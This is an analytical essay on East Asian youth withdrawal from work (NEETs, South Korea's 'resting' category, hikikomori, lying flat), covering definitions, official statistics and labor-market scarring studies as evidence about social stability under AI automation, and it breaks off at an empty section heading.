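# What youth withdrawal from work suggests about social stability under automation

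## What youth withdrawal is, and why it bears on forecasts about AI

Youth withdrawal covers young people who are out of work and not looking for any, live in seclusion, or deliberately limit their effort. Researchers and journalists have described all three in Japan, South Korea, China and Taiwan, and each place has its own slang for them.

Interest in the subject now reaches beyond the region because of artificial intelligence (AI). If AI systems came to do most paid work, or made human effort count for much less, people might revolt, or they might adapt by finding other things to do and other ways to share income. They might also retreat, as some young East Asians have, into their parents' homes or into the least work they can live on. No society has been through such a change, so forecasters have to reason from groups that already live partly outside paid work.

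In *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026), Chan, Bales and two other Google DeepMind researchers reviewed studies of wellbeing among unemployed people, retirees, lottery winners, citizens of Gulf states and financially dependent spouses. They matched each group with a possible future. Lottery winners, for instance, were matched with sudden abundance, and Gulf citizens, many of whom held well-paid state jobs, with governments that guarantee employment. They cautioned that no group is a direct analogue for any future.

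Withdrawn East Asian youth would be a useful addition to that list. They are at the start of working life, they have had no windfall, and observers often say they stopped because striving no longer paid. *Opting out of the system* (2026), an essay from CEIAS, a Bratislava-based institute of Asian studies, presents their disengagement as a rational adaptation to that belief. The essay draws more on policy and public debate than on data about motives, so its explanation is a hypothesis to test. The analogy is also limited because these young people live among a majority who work, and often depend on their parents' earnings. If AI had displaced the parents too, that support would have to come from somewhere else.

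### Three forms and their local names

The local words describe people in different positions, though CEIAS treats them as comparable forms of disillusionment. Someone who is out of work and not looking has left the labor market but may see friends every day. Someone in seclusion has left social life and usually work. Someone who limits effort may have a full-time job and plenty of friends, and has dropped out only of the competition for promotion, property or a prestigious employer.

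| Word | Where | Meaning | Form of withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEET | British coinage, now common in East Asia | Not in employment, education or training, whether or not looking for work | Out of work; some are still looking |
| Resting (*swieosseum*) | South Korea | Survey category for inactive people who give no specific reason such as illness, study or childcare | Out of work and not looking |
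| Full-time children (*quanzhi ernü*) | China | Adults who live with their parents and do housework or care in return for support | Usually out of work and not looking |
| Hikikomori | Japan | People who have stayed mostly at home, cut off from social life, for six months or more | Seclusion |
| Freeter | Japan | People of about 15 to 34 without a full-time permanent job, many of them in casual work | Limited effort, if by choice |
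| Satori ("enlightened") generation | Japan | Young people with little interest in money, careers or consumption | Limited effort |
| Give-up generations (*sampo*, *opo*, *chilpo*, *gupo*) | South Korea | People who have given up dating, marriage and parenthood, then five, seven or nine things | Limited ambition; many have jobs |
| Lying flat (*tangping*) | China | Refusing to compete and doing only what is needed to get by; a 2021 online post made the phrase famous | Limited effort |
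| Let it rot (*bailan*) | China | Accepting, even embracing, a situation that is getting worse | Limited effort, or giving up |

Resting and hikikomori are the two words on which governments build counts, and their definitions need a closer look.

South Korea's labor survey sorts people into the employed, the unemployed and the economically inactive, who neither work nor look for work. Some inactive people are recorded as "resting," which means they did nothing in particular over the past week, according to Kim Jong-uk (김종욱, 2023) in *청년층 '쉬었음' 인구 변화 및 향후 취업 계획 현황*, a statistical note for the Korea Labor Institute. The Korea Times' *More young Koreans opt out of labor market amid AI shift* (2026) reports that the Bank of Korea uses nearly the same definition, counting people who are not working, looking for work, or in education or training, and who have no specific reason such as childcare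 or illness. The unemployment rate is the share of people working or looking for work who are unemployed, so it falls when a job-seeker gives up and rests. The Korea Development Institute, a state think tank, partly attributes the country's low recent rate of around 2% to this, according to Financial News' *Is Youth Unemployment Really Low?* (2025).

Young people classed as "resting" give mixed reasons for not working, though the word suggests idleness. In the 2022 survey, 27.8% of resting people aged 15 to 29 said their main reason was that they could not find the kind of job they wanted, and 23.6% named illness, which the category is supposed to exclude. About 65% hoped to be working within a year. Kim Jong-uk concluded, before the latest rise in resting, that its growth was hard to read as a loss of the will to work. The age range for "youth" also varies by source. South Korean law sets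 it statute by statute, as Mun (2026) points out in *A Tug-of-War?*, and the employment promotion act uses 15 to 34. The Bank of Korea's figures start at 20.

Japan's definition of hikikomori has loosened over time. *ひきこもり支援施策について* (Sano 佐野, 2026), a set of slides by a health ministry specialist, traces the changes. The ministry's 2010 guideline described people who avoid school, work and company outside the home and who have, in principle, stayed mostly at home for at least six months. They may go out if they do not mix with others. The Cabinet Office's survey uses a question about how often people leave the house. It counts those who for at least six months have gone out only for hobbies or to places like the nearest convenience store, or who go out even less. It then excludes people with jobs, people with a physical illness, and homemakers and new parents who still talk with others outside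 the family.

In 2025 the ministry (MHLW) dropped the six-month threshold for offering support. Some people who asked for help had been told to come back once they had been shut in for six months. Support is now open to anyone who is isolated and struggling, and to their families. The change is humane, but it makes the people the term covers much harder to count.

The 2020 psychiatric criteria for hikikomori require physical isolation at home, six months' duration and significant impairment or distress, and they exclude anyone who goes out four or more days a week, according to *Estimating the prevalence and characteristics of people in severe social isolation*. They are broader than earlier clinical criteria, some of which ruled out people with another primary mental disorder. They do not specify how little contact with others a person must have, and *International experience of hikikomori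 (prolonged social withdrawal)* identifies online friendships as an open problem. Clinicians have also reported cases in South Korea and Taiwan, according to *Investigating the Overlap of Hikikomori and Autism Spectrum Disorder*. South Korean researchers have their own term for youth seclusion. *청년 은둔 양상의 변화와 정책 과제* (Kim Seong-a, 김성아, 2025) defines it as hardly ever going out for social activities and having no remaining social ties.

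### Cases that strain the definitions

A thirty-year-old man who is out of work, walks to the convenience store every evening and speaks to nobody would count as hikikomori under the Cabinet Office's definition, but not under the 2020 clinical criteria, because he goes out too often.

A South Korean graduate in her third year of study for the civil service exam is harder to classify. She has no job and in most weeks is not looking for one, so the labor survey counts her as inactive. In the week she applies for the exam, she counts as unemployed, because the survey treats the application as job search. Afterward she is counted as inactive again. She may be studying twelve hours a day throughout. *Civil Service Exams Regain Momentum*, in Asia Business Daily, reports that 105,111 people applied for the 2025 exam for Grade 9, the entry level, or 24.3 for every post. She is out of work for now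 but still competing for a job, so it makes little sense to call her withdrawn until she stops studying. Cho (조), in *청년은 하루를 어떻게 보내는가?*, a study of how young South Koreans spend their days, divides them into those who work, those who are preparing for work and those who are not seeking it. That helps, though no survey can identify exactly when someone stops preparing and starts resting.

One 27-year-old told The Korea Times (2024) that repeated rejections in the final stages of hiring had worn down her mental health, so she had decided to pause and look after herself. She would count as resting in the survey. Whether she has withdrawn or is recovering depends on what she does next, which a single survey cannot show. Cho notes that critics of the label say it blames individuals for a shortage of jobs.

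A Chinese courier who says he is lying flat is employed by every official measure. He is limiting his effort if he passed up a better job he could have had, but if delivering parcels was the best job open to him, he is complaining or joking. The Global Times, a state newspaper, once joked that the young people who claim to lie flat wake at dawn to alarms they set themselves. *Why People "Lie Flat"* associates the phrase with aimlessness and pessimism but also, in Chinese culture, with a search for inner calm. Counts of people who use the phrase therefore measure mood better than behavior.

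### The economies behind the words

The exam candidate stays at her desk because South Korea has two kinds of job. Large firms and the state offer good pay and security, while smaller firms and temporary contracts offer much less of both. Because a person's first job strongly affects lifetime pay and security, years of preparation can be a reasonable investment, as Jang (장, 2019) argues in *청년 취업준비생 증가의 문제점과 개선방안*. Jang rejects the common complaint that the young aim too high. The split also explains why some firms lack staff while many young people lack work. In a year when graduates made up over half of the young unemployed, about 30% of small and medium-sized firms reported staff shortages, according to Business Standard.

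Japan's trouble began when its asset bubble burst in 1991. For more than a decade afterwards, large firms hired fewer new graduates. Those firms recruited mainly straight from school or university, so people who missed out had few second chances, and many drifted into casual work. Survey figures in Sano's slides suggest that seclusion has several causes. Among people aged 15 to 39 who rarely went out, 18.5% gave not attending school or university as the main reason, 14.9% gave leaving a job, and 14.0% gave trouble with other people. The Generation, an online magazine, calls youth unemployment a major driver of seclusion, but these figures make that look too simple.

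China's universities produced about one million graduates in 2000 and more than twelve million in 2025, but the number of suitable jobs did not grow as fast. Chinese speakers call the result involution, meaning competition that intensifies while rewards stay flat. For Taiwan, CEIAS points to low wages, inflation and a gap between what students learn and what industry needs.

### Two ways AI could matter

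AI could cause withdrawal by reducing the number of jobs, or by lowering the return to effort while the jobs remain. The return to effort is what a person expects to gain from working harder, given the size of the reward and the chance of getting it.

A rough formula shows why the two should be kept apart. Let *p* be how much striving raises a person's chance of a good job. Let *V* be how much better that job is than life without striving, supported by parents, savings, odd jobs or the state. Let *c* be the burden of striving in time, money and strain. Striving makes sense when *p* × *V* is greater than *c*. A shortage of jobs usually lowers *p*. But if *V* stays large, as it has in South Korea, more people may take competitive exams and spend longer preparing for them before anyone withdraws. If AI let an untrained worker match a trained one, *V* would shrink, and people would have less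 reason to compete. AI could thus lead to frantic competition in one country and indifference in another.

Researchers disagree about the evidence for the first channel. Several studies of the United States and Sweden have found falling employment or hiring among young workers in occupations with high AI exposure, meaning that AI could do many of the tasks involved. Other researchers find that the effect weakens once they account for remote work, or find no distinct drop in junior hiring since AI chatbots arrived. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) reviews these results and treats the question as unresolved. The Korea Times reported that South Korea's central bank has discussed the rise in resting in the context of both a shift toward AI and weak growth, whose effects are difficult to separate.

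The evidence for the second channel is so far mostly anecdotal. In interviews with computing students for *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026), one said that people around them declare they are "never going to get a job" and let AI do their coursework. Another described students who want only the degree, and a third wondered about changing subject. The researchers interpret this through expectancy-value theory, which explains effort by how likely success seems and how much it is worth. Computer science used to be hard but worth the effort, and some students now doubt that it is still worth it. The first student, though, was describing other people and suspected them of making excuses. Interviews like these show that some students think this way, but they cannot show how many act on it.

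### What counts as stability

Social stability here means the absence of mass unrest, political violence and breakdown of government. A country can be stable in this sense even if its people are miserable. Wellbeing is a separate matter, within which Chan and colleagues distinguish people's day-to-day emotions, their judgment of their lives as a whole, and their sense of purpose. Political participation is also separate from stability. The economist Albert Hirschman called leaving a failing institution "exit" and protesting to change it "voice", and a society with a great deal of exit and very little voice could look calm.

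Governments do not always distinguish withdrawal from disorder. Chinese authorities treat lying flat as a moral and ideological threat, CEIAS writes, while Japan absorbs its withdrawn youth into what the essay calls "a stable, if not stagnant, social order." If refusing to strive already counts as disorder, withdrawal is destabilizing by definition and there is nothing left to investigate. Individual crimes can also mislead. After killings in Kawasaki and in the Nerima ward of Tokyo in 2019, Japan's health minister warned the public against casually linking such cases to hikikomori, a message Sano still puts at the front of the slides. Even a proven link would concern a handful of violent people, not mass unrest.

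The following sections take the evidence by method, in the order given here. Official counts give the size of each group, but they are hard to compare across countries because agencies define the groups differently. Labor-market studies can follow people who started work in bad years and isolate the effects of weak hiring, which bears on the first channel; attitude surveys and experiments bear on the second. Wellbeing studies measure how people outside work fare, and interviews and household studies, usually of small numbers of people, describe how they live and who supports them financially. Election results, protest records and opinion polls come closest to testing stability directly, although few of them identify who has withdrawn. Policy records show what governments tried, but only program evaluations can show whether it helped. Models and scenarios, which come last, are the only evidence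 that deals with advanced AI directly, but they depend on assumptions about human behavior that the earlier evidence can check only in part.

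## Official counts: how many young people have withdrawn

The unemployment rate, the figure newspapers quote most often about young people in East Asia, is a poor measure of withdrawal because it falls when job-seekers give up looking for work.

In October 2026, roughly 430 of every 1,000 young people in South Korea had jobs, 24 were looking for work and 546 were doing neither. The unemployment rate leaves out the last group, so it was about 5.3% (24 of 454). If ten of the job-seekers gave up looking, the rate would fall to about 3.2% (14 of 444), though the share of young people with jobs would still be 43%.

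South Korea had a milder case of this in the same month. The share of people aged 15 to 29 in work fell by 1.7 percentage points over the year to 42.9%, according to 김 (2026), in *취업자 4개월 연속 10만명대 증가…청년 취업자 48개월째·40대 8개월째 감소*. Their unemployment rate also fell, by 0.1 point to 5.2%. The official rate counts people as unemployed only if they could start work at once and have looked for work in the past four weeks, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's employment growth hits 5-month high in August* (2026). An "expanded" rate, which adds discouraged people and some part-timers, rose by 0.4 point to 15.1% for the young.

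Youth unemployment can also rise because young people who had withdrawn start looking for work again. 서울신문's *‘쉬었음’ 벗어나 구직 나섰지만 청년 취업자 46개월 연속 감소* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the number of young people resting fell for a seventh month, to 395,000, while youth unemployment climbed to 5.4%, its highest in four years. Some people had resumed looking for work but had not found any. A forecaster who watched only the unemployment rate would have mistaken this partial return to the labor market for a deterioration.

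### China

China's National Bureau of Statistics surveys urban households every month. It counts people as unemployed if they have no job, have looked for work in the past three months and could start within two weeks. Its youth rate covers ages 16 to 24 and leaves out students.

That rate reached 18.9% in August 2026, equal to the highest since the bureau adopted its present method (Cheng, *China's Youth Unemployment Hits Record High*, 2026). It fell to 18.0% in September, which the bureau attributed to graduates finding jobs (华商网, *国家统计局公布9月份分年龄组失业率数据*, 2026), and to 17.2% in October (东方财富网, *国家统计局发布2026年10月份分年龄组失业率数据*, 2026). A late-summer peak is normal because each year's graduates start looking for work at the same time. The rate for people aged 30 to 59 was 3.9% in all three months, so the difficulty is mostly in getting a first job.

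The "record" goes back only to December 2023. Under the old method, the rate hit 21.3% in June 2023, and the bureau stopped publishing it that August. It resumed in January 2024 with a figure of 14.9% for December 2023 and a new rule. Students looking for work used to count as unemployed, but the bureau now excluded them because, it said, they are mainly studying. This is a fair distinction, since a student looking for a weekend job is in a different position from a graduate with no income. But the bureau changed the rule just after a run of embarrassing numbers, and the two series can't be joined. The drop from 21.3% to 14.9% reflects both the new method and the usual fall between June and December, and 18.9% in 2026 may be better or worse than 21.3% in 2023.

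The unemployment rate counts only people in the labor force, so neither figure means that a fifth of young Chinese are out of work and looking. When the old rate stood at about 20%, the bureau's spokesman said that China's cities had some 96 million people aged 16 to 24, of whom about 33 million were in the labor force and about 6 million were looking for jobs. Those 6 million were about a fifth of the labor force in that age group but only about 6% of the age group as a whole. Most of those outside the labor force were studying.

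Zhang Dandan, an economist at Peking University, estimated in the magazine Caixin in July 2023 that 16 million young people who were not students were lying flat at home or living off their parents. If they counted as unemployed, Zhang wrote, the rate for March 2023 would have been 46.5% instead of the official 19.7%. Adding 16 million to the bureau's rounded figures of 6 million unemployed and 33 million in the labour force gives a similar rate of 45% (22 million out of 49 million). These rates are upper limits because they assume that all 16 million would work if they could, although some were surely ill, raising children or waiting for an exam. Even so, the official rate leaves out a group that may be more than twice as large as the unemployed group it counts.

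Some young people who withdraw from work later look for jobs again. EconoTimes' *China’s Youth Joblessness Stands at 18% as Some in Dali Seek Work* (2026) relays Wall Street Journal interviews with young people who had gone to Dali, a town in the southwest, to get away from work and now wanted jobs. One of them, aged 26, had gone three years without a full-time job and said, "I've had enough rest." The unemployment rate would have excluded this person in any month without paid work or a job search. Applying for jobs again would make them count as unemployed and raise the rate. The interviews don't show how many others are doing the same.

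The official counts also leave out people who lie flat in a job, since anyone who does at least an hour of paid work in the survey week counts as employed.

### South Korea

South Korea comes closest to counting withdrawal directly, because its monthly labor survey has the category "resting." The usual headline number covers all ages, so it greatly overstates withdrawal among young people. *20·30대 68만명이 그냥 쉰다…3명 중 1명 "원하는 일자리 없어"* (양, 2026) reports that 2.551 million people were resting in August 2026, of whom 966,000 were in their sixties. There were 377,000 in their twenties and 303,000 in their thirties, together about a quarter of the total.

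The total number of people classed as resting (쉬었음) rose for years and reached a record 2.641 million in 2025. The August 2026 figure was the first to fall in four years, according to 서울신문's *취업준비 적극 나선 청년… ‘쉬었음’ 인구 4년 만에 감소* (2026). In October, 371,000 people aged 15 to 29 were resting, 9.4% fewer than a year earlier. Population decline explains only a small part of that drop, since the age group shrank by about 2% over the year.

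It would be natural to conclude that young South Koreans are going back to work. Mostly they are not. The number with jobs has fallen for 48 months in a row, and the share of people aged 15 to 29 who are working or looking was 47.2% in May 2026, down 2.3 points in a year, according to The Korea Times' *Economically active youths down in May amid job market uncertainties* (2026). For those who had been out of work longest, there is better evidence of where they went. 박 (2026), in *퇴사 1년 넘은 2030 '쉬었음' 4.5만명↓…역대 최대폭 감소*, worked through the survey's individual records for the news agency Newsis and picked out resting people in their twenties and thirties who had left their last job at least a year earlier:

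| October | Resting, aged 20 to 39, last job a year or more ago |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 248,492 |
| 2024 | 302,243 |
| 2025 | 345,689 |
| 2026 | 300,829 |

The fall in 2026 was the largest for any October since the series began in 2003, and more than half of it came from people aged 20 to 24. Over the same year, the number of people in their twenties and thirties who had been out of a job that long and were attending a school or cram school rose by about 47,000, slightly more than the fall in the number resting. Newsis's figures do not track the same individuals, so the match could be a coincidence, but most likely many people moved from resting to studying. In the previous section's terms, they had rejoined the competition but were no nearer to a job.

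### The 22.3% figure

Press reports have said that 22.3% of all South Koreans aged 20 to 34 are resting, which cannot be right. The age group has about nine million people, so 22.3% would be about two million. Subtracting the 1.22 million resting people aged 60 or over from 양's total for August 2026 leaves only about 1.33 million of all younger ages, and the 2025 record was not much higher.

The same article supports a tighter limit. The changes it lists imply that about 760,000 people aged 20 to 39 were resting in August 2025. Even if all of them were under 35, they would be only 8% of the nine million.

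The 22.3% figure makes sense as a share of the economically inactive, which is the base the Bank of Korea uses. If 760,000 people were 22.3% of that base, it would be 3.4 million, but the true base is smaller because some of the 760,000 were in their late thirties. An inactive population of around three million out of nine million is about what one would expect when 58.5% of people in their twenties, and a larger share of people in their early thirties, have jobs.

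The mistake makes withdrawal look about three times as common as it is. The correct version can also mislead. Students make up much of the inactive population at these ages, so a fall in student numbers alone can raise the resting share.

### Japan

The best-known Japanese estimate is 1.46 million hikikomori aged 15 to 64. It comes from a November 2022 survey in which the Cabinet Office approached 30,000 people aged 10 to 69 and got usable answers from about 13,800 (46%). Of the roughly 11,300 respondents aged 15 to 64, about 230, or 2%, met the office's definition. Applying that share to the whole population of that age gives the 1.46 million.

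So the estimate is based on questionnaires from about 230 people. Sampling error alone is roughly 200,000 in either direction, but the larger worry is the 54% who did not answer. If people in seclusion were half as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share would be close to 4%, and the total nearly double. The bias might also run the other way, because someone who is at home all day is easy to reach. The survey provides no way to tell which.

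The 1.46 million figure does not describe a youth problem, because more than half of the people counted are over 40. A little over 600,000 are under 40. The rate was about 2% both above and below that age, but the older group is larger. Many of the older hikikomori started work in the lean years after the bubble burst, but others withdrew in middle age.

The count depends at least as much on the definition of withdrawal as on the sample. The Cabinet Office's 2015 survey, which covered only ages 15 to 39, gave a broad count of 541,000. Of these, 365,000 went out for their hobbies, and the other 176,000 never went further than the neighborhood shops. Including the hobby group roughly triples the count.

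Researchers at the University of Tsukuba compared rival definitions of hikikomori and found that they cover largely different people. This makes sense because some definitions depend on trips outside and others on company or distress. Findings about the health or family life of people who meet one definition therefore cannot be assumed to apply to the 1.46 million.

The trend is hard to interpret for similar reasons. The 2015 estimate of 541,000 and the office's 2018 estimate of 613,000 people aged 40 to 64 add up to 1.15 million, well below the 2022 total. Part of the rise may be real, and about a fifth of those counted in 2022 linked their seclusion to the pandemic. The surveys also used samples of different sizes, and the two earlier ones each found only about 50 hikikomori.

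Japan's labor force survey separately counts people aged 15 to 34 who are out of the labor force and neither studying nor keeping house. There are about 600,000 of them, or 2.5% of the age group. Japanese officials often call this group NEETs, but it excludes job-seekers and homemakers, whom other countries count as NEETs.

### Taiwan, and a common scale

Taiwan's labor survey resembles South Korea's but has no category as prominent as "resting." Unemployment among people aged 15 to 24 has been around 11 or 12% in recent years, compared with less than 4% for the whole workforce. The survey sorts inactive people into students, homemakers, the old or disabled, those who want work but are not looking, and "other." Withdrawn young people are presumably split between the last two groups, with some perhaps counted as homemakers, so there is no good official estimate of their number.

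Dividing each count by the total population of that age group makes the four places easier to compare than dividing by the labor force or the inactive population. The results below are approximate.

| Who | Ages | Date | Share of the whole age group |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, urban job-seekers (students included) | 16–24 | mid-2023 | 6% |
| Taiwan, job-seekers | 15–24 | mid-2020s | 4% |
| South Korea, job-seekers | 15–29 | October 2026 | 2.4% |
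| South Korea, resting | 15–29 | October 2026 | 4.7% |
| Japan, out of the labor force and not studying or keeping house | 15–34 | mid-2020s | 2.5% |
| Japan, hikikomori (Cabinet Office definition) | 15–39 | November 2022 | 2% |

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, publishes a NEET rate using a single definition. In 2022 the rate was about 18% for South Koreans aged 15 to 29, compared with an average of about 13% across members, which do not include China or Taiwan. The South Korean rate is far above the 7% or so who are resting or looking for work, partly because the OECD counts only formal education, so a graduate in a cram school is a NEET. A young mother at home is also a NEET. The 18% figure is a reasonable upper limit on how many young South Koreans are outside work, but it is far too high as a measure of how many have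 stopped trying.

On these numbers, roughly 2 to 5% of young people in South Korea and Japan have left work and are not looking for it, or live in seclusion. China's share could be several times that if Zhang's estimate is anywhere near right. No country has an official figure for people who limit their effort at work, because they have jobs and the surveys do not measure effort.

### Reasons, duration and cause

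South Korea's statisticians ask resting people why they are resting. In August 2026, 35.2% of those aged 15 to 29 and 32.3% of those in their thirties said that they could not find the job they wanted, 양 reported. This was the most common reason in both groups, while poor health was the most common in every other age group. The share had risen in a year by 1.1 percentage points among those aged 15 to 29 and by 5.0 points among those in their thirties. In 2022, it was 27.8% among those aged 15 to 29.

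The labor survey records only one main reason per person, so it misses combinations of reasons. In 2025 the Korea Employment Information Service, a state research body, surveyed about 3,200 people aged 25 to 34 who had rested for a year or more, and let them give several reasons. About 38% cited a lack of suitable jobs, 28% burnout and 25% psychological difficulties. Another 35% said they had been studying or improving themselves, which does not quite fit the idea of resting.

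The answer "I could not find the job I wanted" is also ambiguous. It could come from someone who applied for forty jobs and got none, or from someone who turned down a small firm to hold out for a large one. Willingness to work is hard to measure too. The share of inactive South Koreans who hoped to take a job or start a business within a year was 19.9%, the lowest since 2018. But over the same year the inactive population gained 232,000 people aged 70 or more and lost 43,000 in their twenties, so ageing, rather than weaker motivation, could account for the whole decline.

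Duration is harder still to measure, because a monthly survey counts only the people who are resting at the time. It will find 300,000 people whether 25,000 start resting each month and stay for a year or 100,000 start each month and stay for three months. The first country has a growing group of people who may never come back, while the second has many people taking a break between jobs. Newsis's count of those who left work a year or more ago, 45% of all resting people aged 20 to 39, suggests that South Korea has plenty of both. But the count measures time since the last job, not time spent resting, and it excludes people who have never worked. The Employment Information Service found an average spell of nearly two years, but only among people who had already been resting for more than a year. Monthly surveys are also more likely to include people in long spells than those in short ones.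 In Japan's 2018 survey, nearly half of the middle-aged hikikomori had been secluded for seven years or more, but this does not mean that half of all people who withdraw stay withdrawn that long.

South Korea had 196,000 fewer workers aged 15 to 29 in October 2026 than a year earlier. The age group itself had shrunk by 141,000, which would have removed about 63,000 workers, or a third of the loss, even if the same proportion had held jobs as before. The other two-thirds came from a fall in that proportion, and the monthly figures don't show how much of this was due to weak growth, changes in hiring or AI. Youth employment had been falling for 48 months, since November 2022. ChatGPT came out on the last day of that month, after the survey week, so chatbots cannot have started the decline, though they may have added to it since.

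## Labor-market studies: what weak hiring does to young people

Young people without jobs differ from young people with jobs in health, schooling, family and much else, so comparing the two groups cannot show what weak hiring does. Economists therefore compare people who faced different job markets through no choice of their own, such as those who left school in a slump and those who left in a boom. If men who left in a slump still earn less ten years later, the slump is the likely reason. Other researchers track people over time to see what happens to those who have been out of work for one year or for three. To look for effects of AI, researchers compare industries where AI could do much of the work with industries where it could do little.

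The studies below measure jobs and pay, not seclusion. They can still test the demand explanation of youth withdrawal, which is that young people stop looking because there is too little decent work to find.

### Japan's employment ice age

A regular employee in Japan (*seishain*) works full time on a contract with no end date, and the courts make dismissal hard. Workers on fixed terms or part-time hours earn less and lose their jobs first in a downturn. Because regular employees were hard to dismiss, firms responded to the slump of the 1990s by cutting recruitment. The employment rate of new university graduates fell from 81.3% in 1991 to 55% in 2003, according to Asia Business Daily's *One Additional Year of Youth Unemployment Leads to a 6.7% Drop*. The Japanese call the years from 1993 to 2004 the employment ice age.

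Genda, Kondo and Ohta (2007), in *Long-Term Effects of a Recession at Labor Market Entry in Japan*, measured what a bad start did to men's later careers. They took labor force surveys from 1986 to 2005, with answers from about 93,000 men who had left school one to twelve years earlier, and gave each man the unemployment rate of his region in the year he left. In simplified form, they then estimated this equation:

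log pay = β × (unemployment at entry) + γ × (unemployment now) + effects of region, year, schooling and experience

Here β measures scarring, the lasting loss from a bad start. The economists let β differ by years since leaving school to see whether the loss fades. The region effects remove anything that is always true of a region, and the year effects remove anything that hit the whole country at once. If unemployment rose by two points in Hokkaido and one point in Tokyo between two graduating years, the estimate depends on whether the pay of new school leavers fell more in Hokkaido.

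The table shows the effects of entering the labor market when the unemployment rate is one percentage point higher. The employment effects come from Kondo's later summary, *Cohort Effects as Source of Inter- & Intra-generational Inequality* (Japan SPOTLIGHT, 2012).

| Outcome over the next 12 years | Men without college | Men with college |
|---|---|---|
| Annual pay, Japan | 5 to 7% lower throughout | 4.6% lower at first, 2.3% lower by the end |
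| Chance of having a job, Japan | 3 points lower | Almost no change |
| Chance of full-time work if employed, Japan | 2 points lower | Almost no change |
| Annual pay, United States | Lower only for a short time | Lower, fading over about ten years |

American men without college recovered quickly and Japanese men without college did not. Genda and colleagues attribute this to Japan's split between regular and other jobs. Most Japanese school leavers get a regular job straight from school, so employers take the lack of one as a bad sign. Hiring someone who already has a regular job, even a poor one, is cheaper than finding out whether an applicant without one is better than he looks, so the leaver who missed out at first remains without a regular job. Two results fit this explanation. When they allowed for the share of each cohort in regular jobs, the loss for men without college shrank by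 about three percentage points in the first six years. The losses were also larger near the bottom of the pay distribution than near the top.

Kondo had already tested the effect of the first job itself. People who missed a regular job at graduation were 50 percentage points less likely to have one ten years later. To rule out that they were simply weaker candidates, Kondo used the variation in first jobs that came from the state of the job market at graduation. The gap remained, so differences in aptitude or taste for regular work do not explain it.

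A weakness of the regional pay estimates is that they rest on only 4% of the variation in Japan's regional unemployment. Region effects, year effects and regional trends together account for the other 96%. The estimates probably also understate the losses, because the surveys recorded where men lived when interviewed rather than where they had left school.

In *Scars of the Job Market "Ice-Age"*, Kondo (2023) reran the earlier analysis with younger men included, covering those who left school from 1984 to 2013. The older cohorts still showed scarring, but among men who left from 1993 onward, Kondo found mostly insignificant effects of unemployment at entry. This may be good news for individuals. Young men now change jobs more often, and in the mid-2000s many employers began to let people who had graduated up to three years earlier apply for openings meant for new graduates. Both changes make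 it easier to recover from a bad start.

But men who left school in the recovery of 2005 to 2009 hardly did better than those who had left in the worst years. Regular employment and income fell for the ice-age cohorts and stayed low for the cohorts after them, although the pay of full-time employees recovered somewhat. Employment among young men, especially those with only a high school education, fell from the mid-1980s, well before the bubble burst, until about 2010. Kondo suspects that the long recession permanently damaged young men's prospects, though the early start of the decline suggests that there was another cause as well. The finding is also uncertain because a study with richer data might still detect scarring in the younger cohorts.

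Edaily, a South Korean business newspaper, reported in 2026 that after years of labor shortage, the share of the ice-age generation in regular jobs, now in middle age, had nearly caught up with that of older cohorts, but its wages had not. *The Lingering Effects of Japan's "Employment Ice Age"* reports that workers in their early forties earned over ¥50,000 a month less than the bubble generation did at that age. Average pay was falling in those years, so a bad start does not explain the whole gap.

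In 2007 Genda and colleagues worried that poverty concentrated in a few cohorts might cause social unrest, but their data could not test that. The Japanese studies do show that weak hiring pushed many men into insecure, badly paid work and some out of work altogether, though most of those harmed kept working.

### South Korea: the cost of time out of work

The Bank of Korea has studied young people who take a long time to start work, Asia Business Daily reported in January 2026. Of those who had been without a job for one year, 66.1% were in regular employment five years later, compared with 56.2% of those who had been without one for three years. Each additional year out of work was associated with 6.7% lower real wages later.

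*More Than 3 Years Unemployed Even After Graduation* (Financial News, 2026) reports that among young South Koreans who have left education and have no job, one in five has been in that position for more than three years, the highest share on record. A long gap lowers a person's chances of getting a regular job, but more than half of the people in the Bank's three-year group did end up in one.

The gap itself may not cause all of the difference between one year and three. Imagine 100 job-seekers, half of whom have a 70% chance of finding work in any year and half a 20% chance. The average chance is 45%. After a year most of the strong candidates have found work, and the average among those left is 34%. After two years it is 26%. Long-term job-seekers now do much worse than new ones, although nobody's prospects have worsened. Economists can adjust for schooling and age, but an employer may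 see weaknesses that a survey does not record. Kondo's study of first jobs in Japan handles this problem better, because a recession pushes both strong and weak candidates out of regular work.

A second Bank study from the same month looked at young people who are resting. *More young Koreans abandon job searches* (Kim Yeon-jae, 2026) reported that each further year without work raised the chance of resting by 4% and cut the chance of finding a job by 3.1%. These figures may be percentage points, the usual unit for such estimates, because press reports often write "percent" where economists mean points. For a person with a 20% chance of resting, a 4% rise would take it to 20.8%, while a four-point rise would take it to 24%. Either way the yearly effect is modest, and it would take several years to turn a typical job-seeker into someone who has given up.

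The study's other figures are harder to explain by young people failing to find a first job. Between 2019 and 2025 the number of resting young people who had worked before rose from 360,000 to 477,000, while the number who had never worked stayed at about 100,000. Almost all of the increase therefore came from people who had left or lost a job. Over the same years the number who said they did not want a job rose from 287,000 to 450,000, a larger increase than in the total number resting. Weak demand for workers could still explain this if a bad first job, or a long search after it, makes people want to work less. But we would expect the same figures if people had come to value work less, and counts of their answers can't show which explanation is right.

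The wording of the answers is also uncertain. Shin (2025), in *In South Korea, more young adults economically ‘inactive,’ especially women, college grads*, gives the most common reason for resting in one survey as "a lack of desire to find a job", at 38.1%. In the Korea Employment Information Service's 2025 survey, whose other percentages nearly match, about 38% cited a lack of suitable jobs. These are probably two translations of the same answer, but the first attributes resting to young people's motivation and the second to the jobs available.

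Part of the reason people don't take a worse job sooner is that a poor first job also lowers their later pay. Jang Sehee, in *Increase in Employment Regardless of Major During Recession*, reported on a Bank of Korea study that used panel data from 2002 to 2019. In downturns, more graduates took jobs unrelated to their degree, and they continued to lose pay afterwards. A graduate therefore has to weigh the pay lost by waiting, about 6.7% of later wages for each year, against the pay lost by starting in a poorly matched job.

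Korean firms increasingly recruit people who already have experience, so young people wait longer for work. The Bank of Korea estimated in February 2025 that this shift explained 40% of the gap in employment rates between people in their twenties and thirties, according to Asia Business Daily's *Narrowed Job Market for 20s*. It also estimated that starting late cut lifetime earnings by about 13%. The shift began before chatbots arrived, which makes AI's effect harder to measure.

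### AI and the first job

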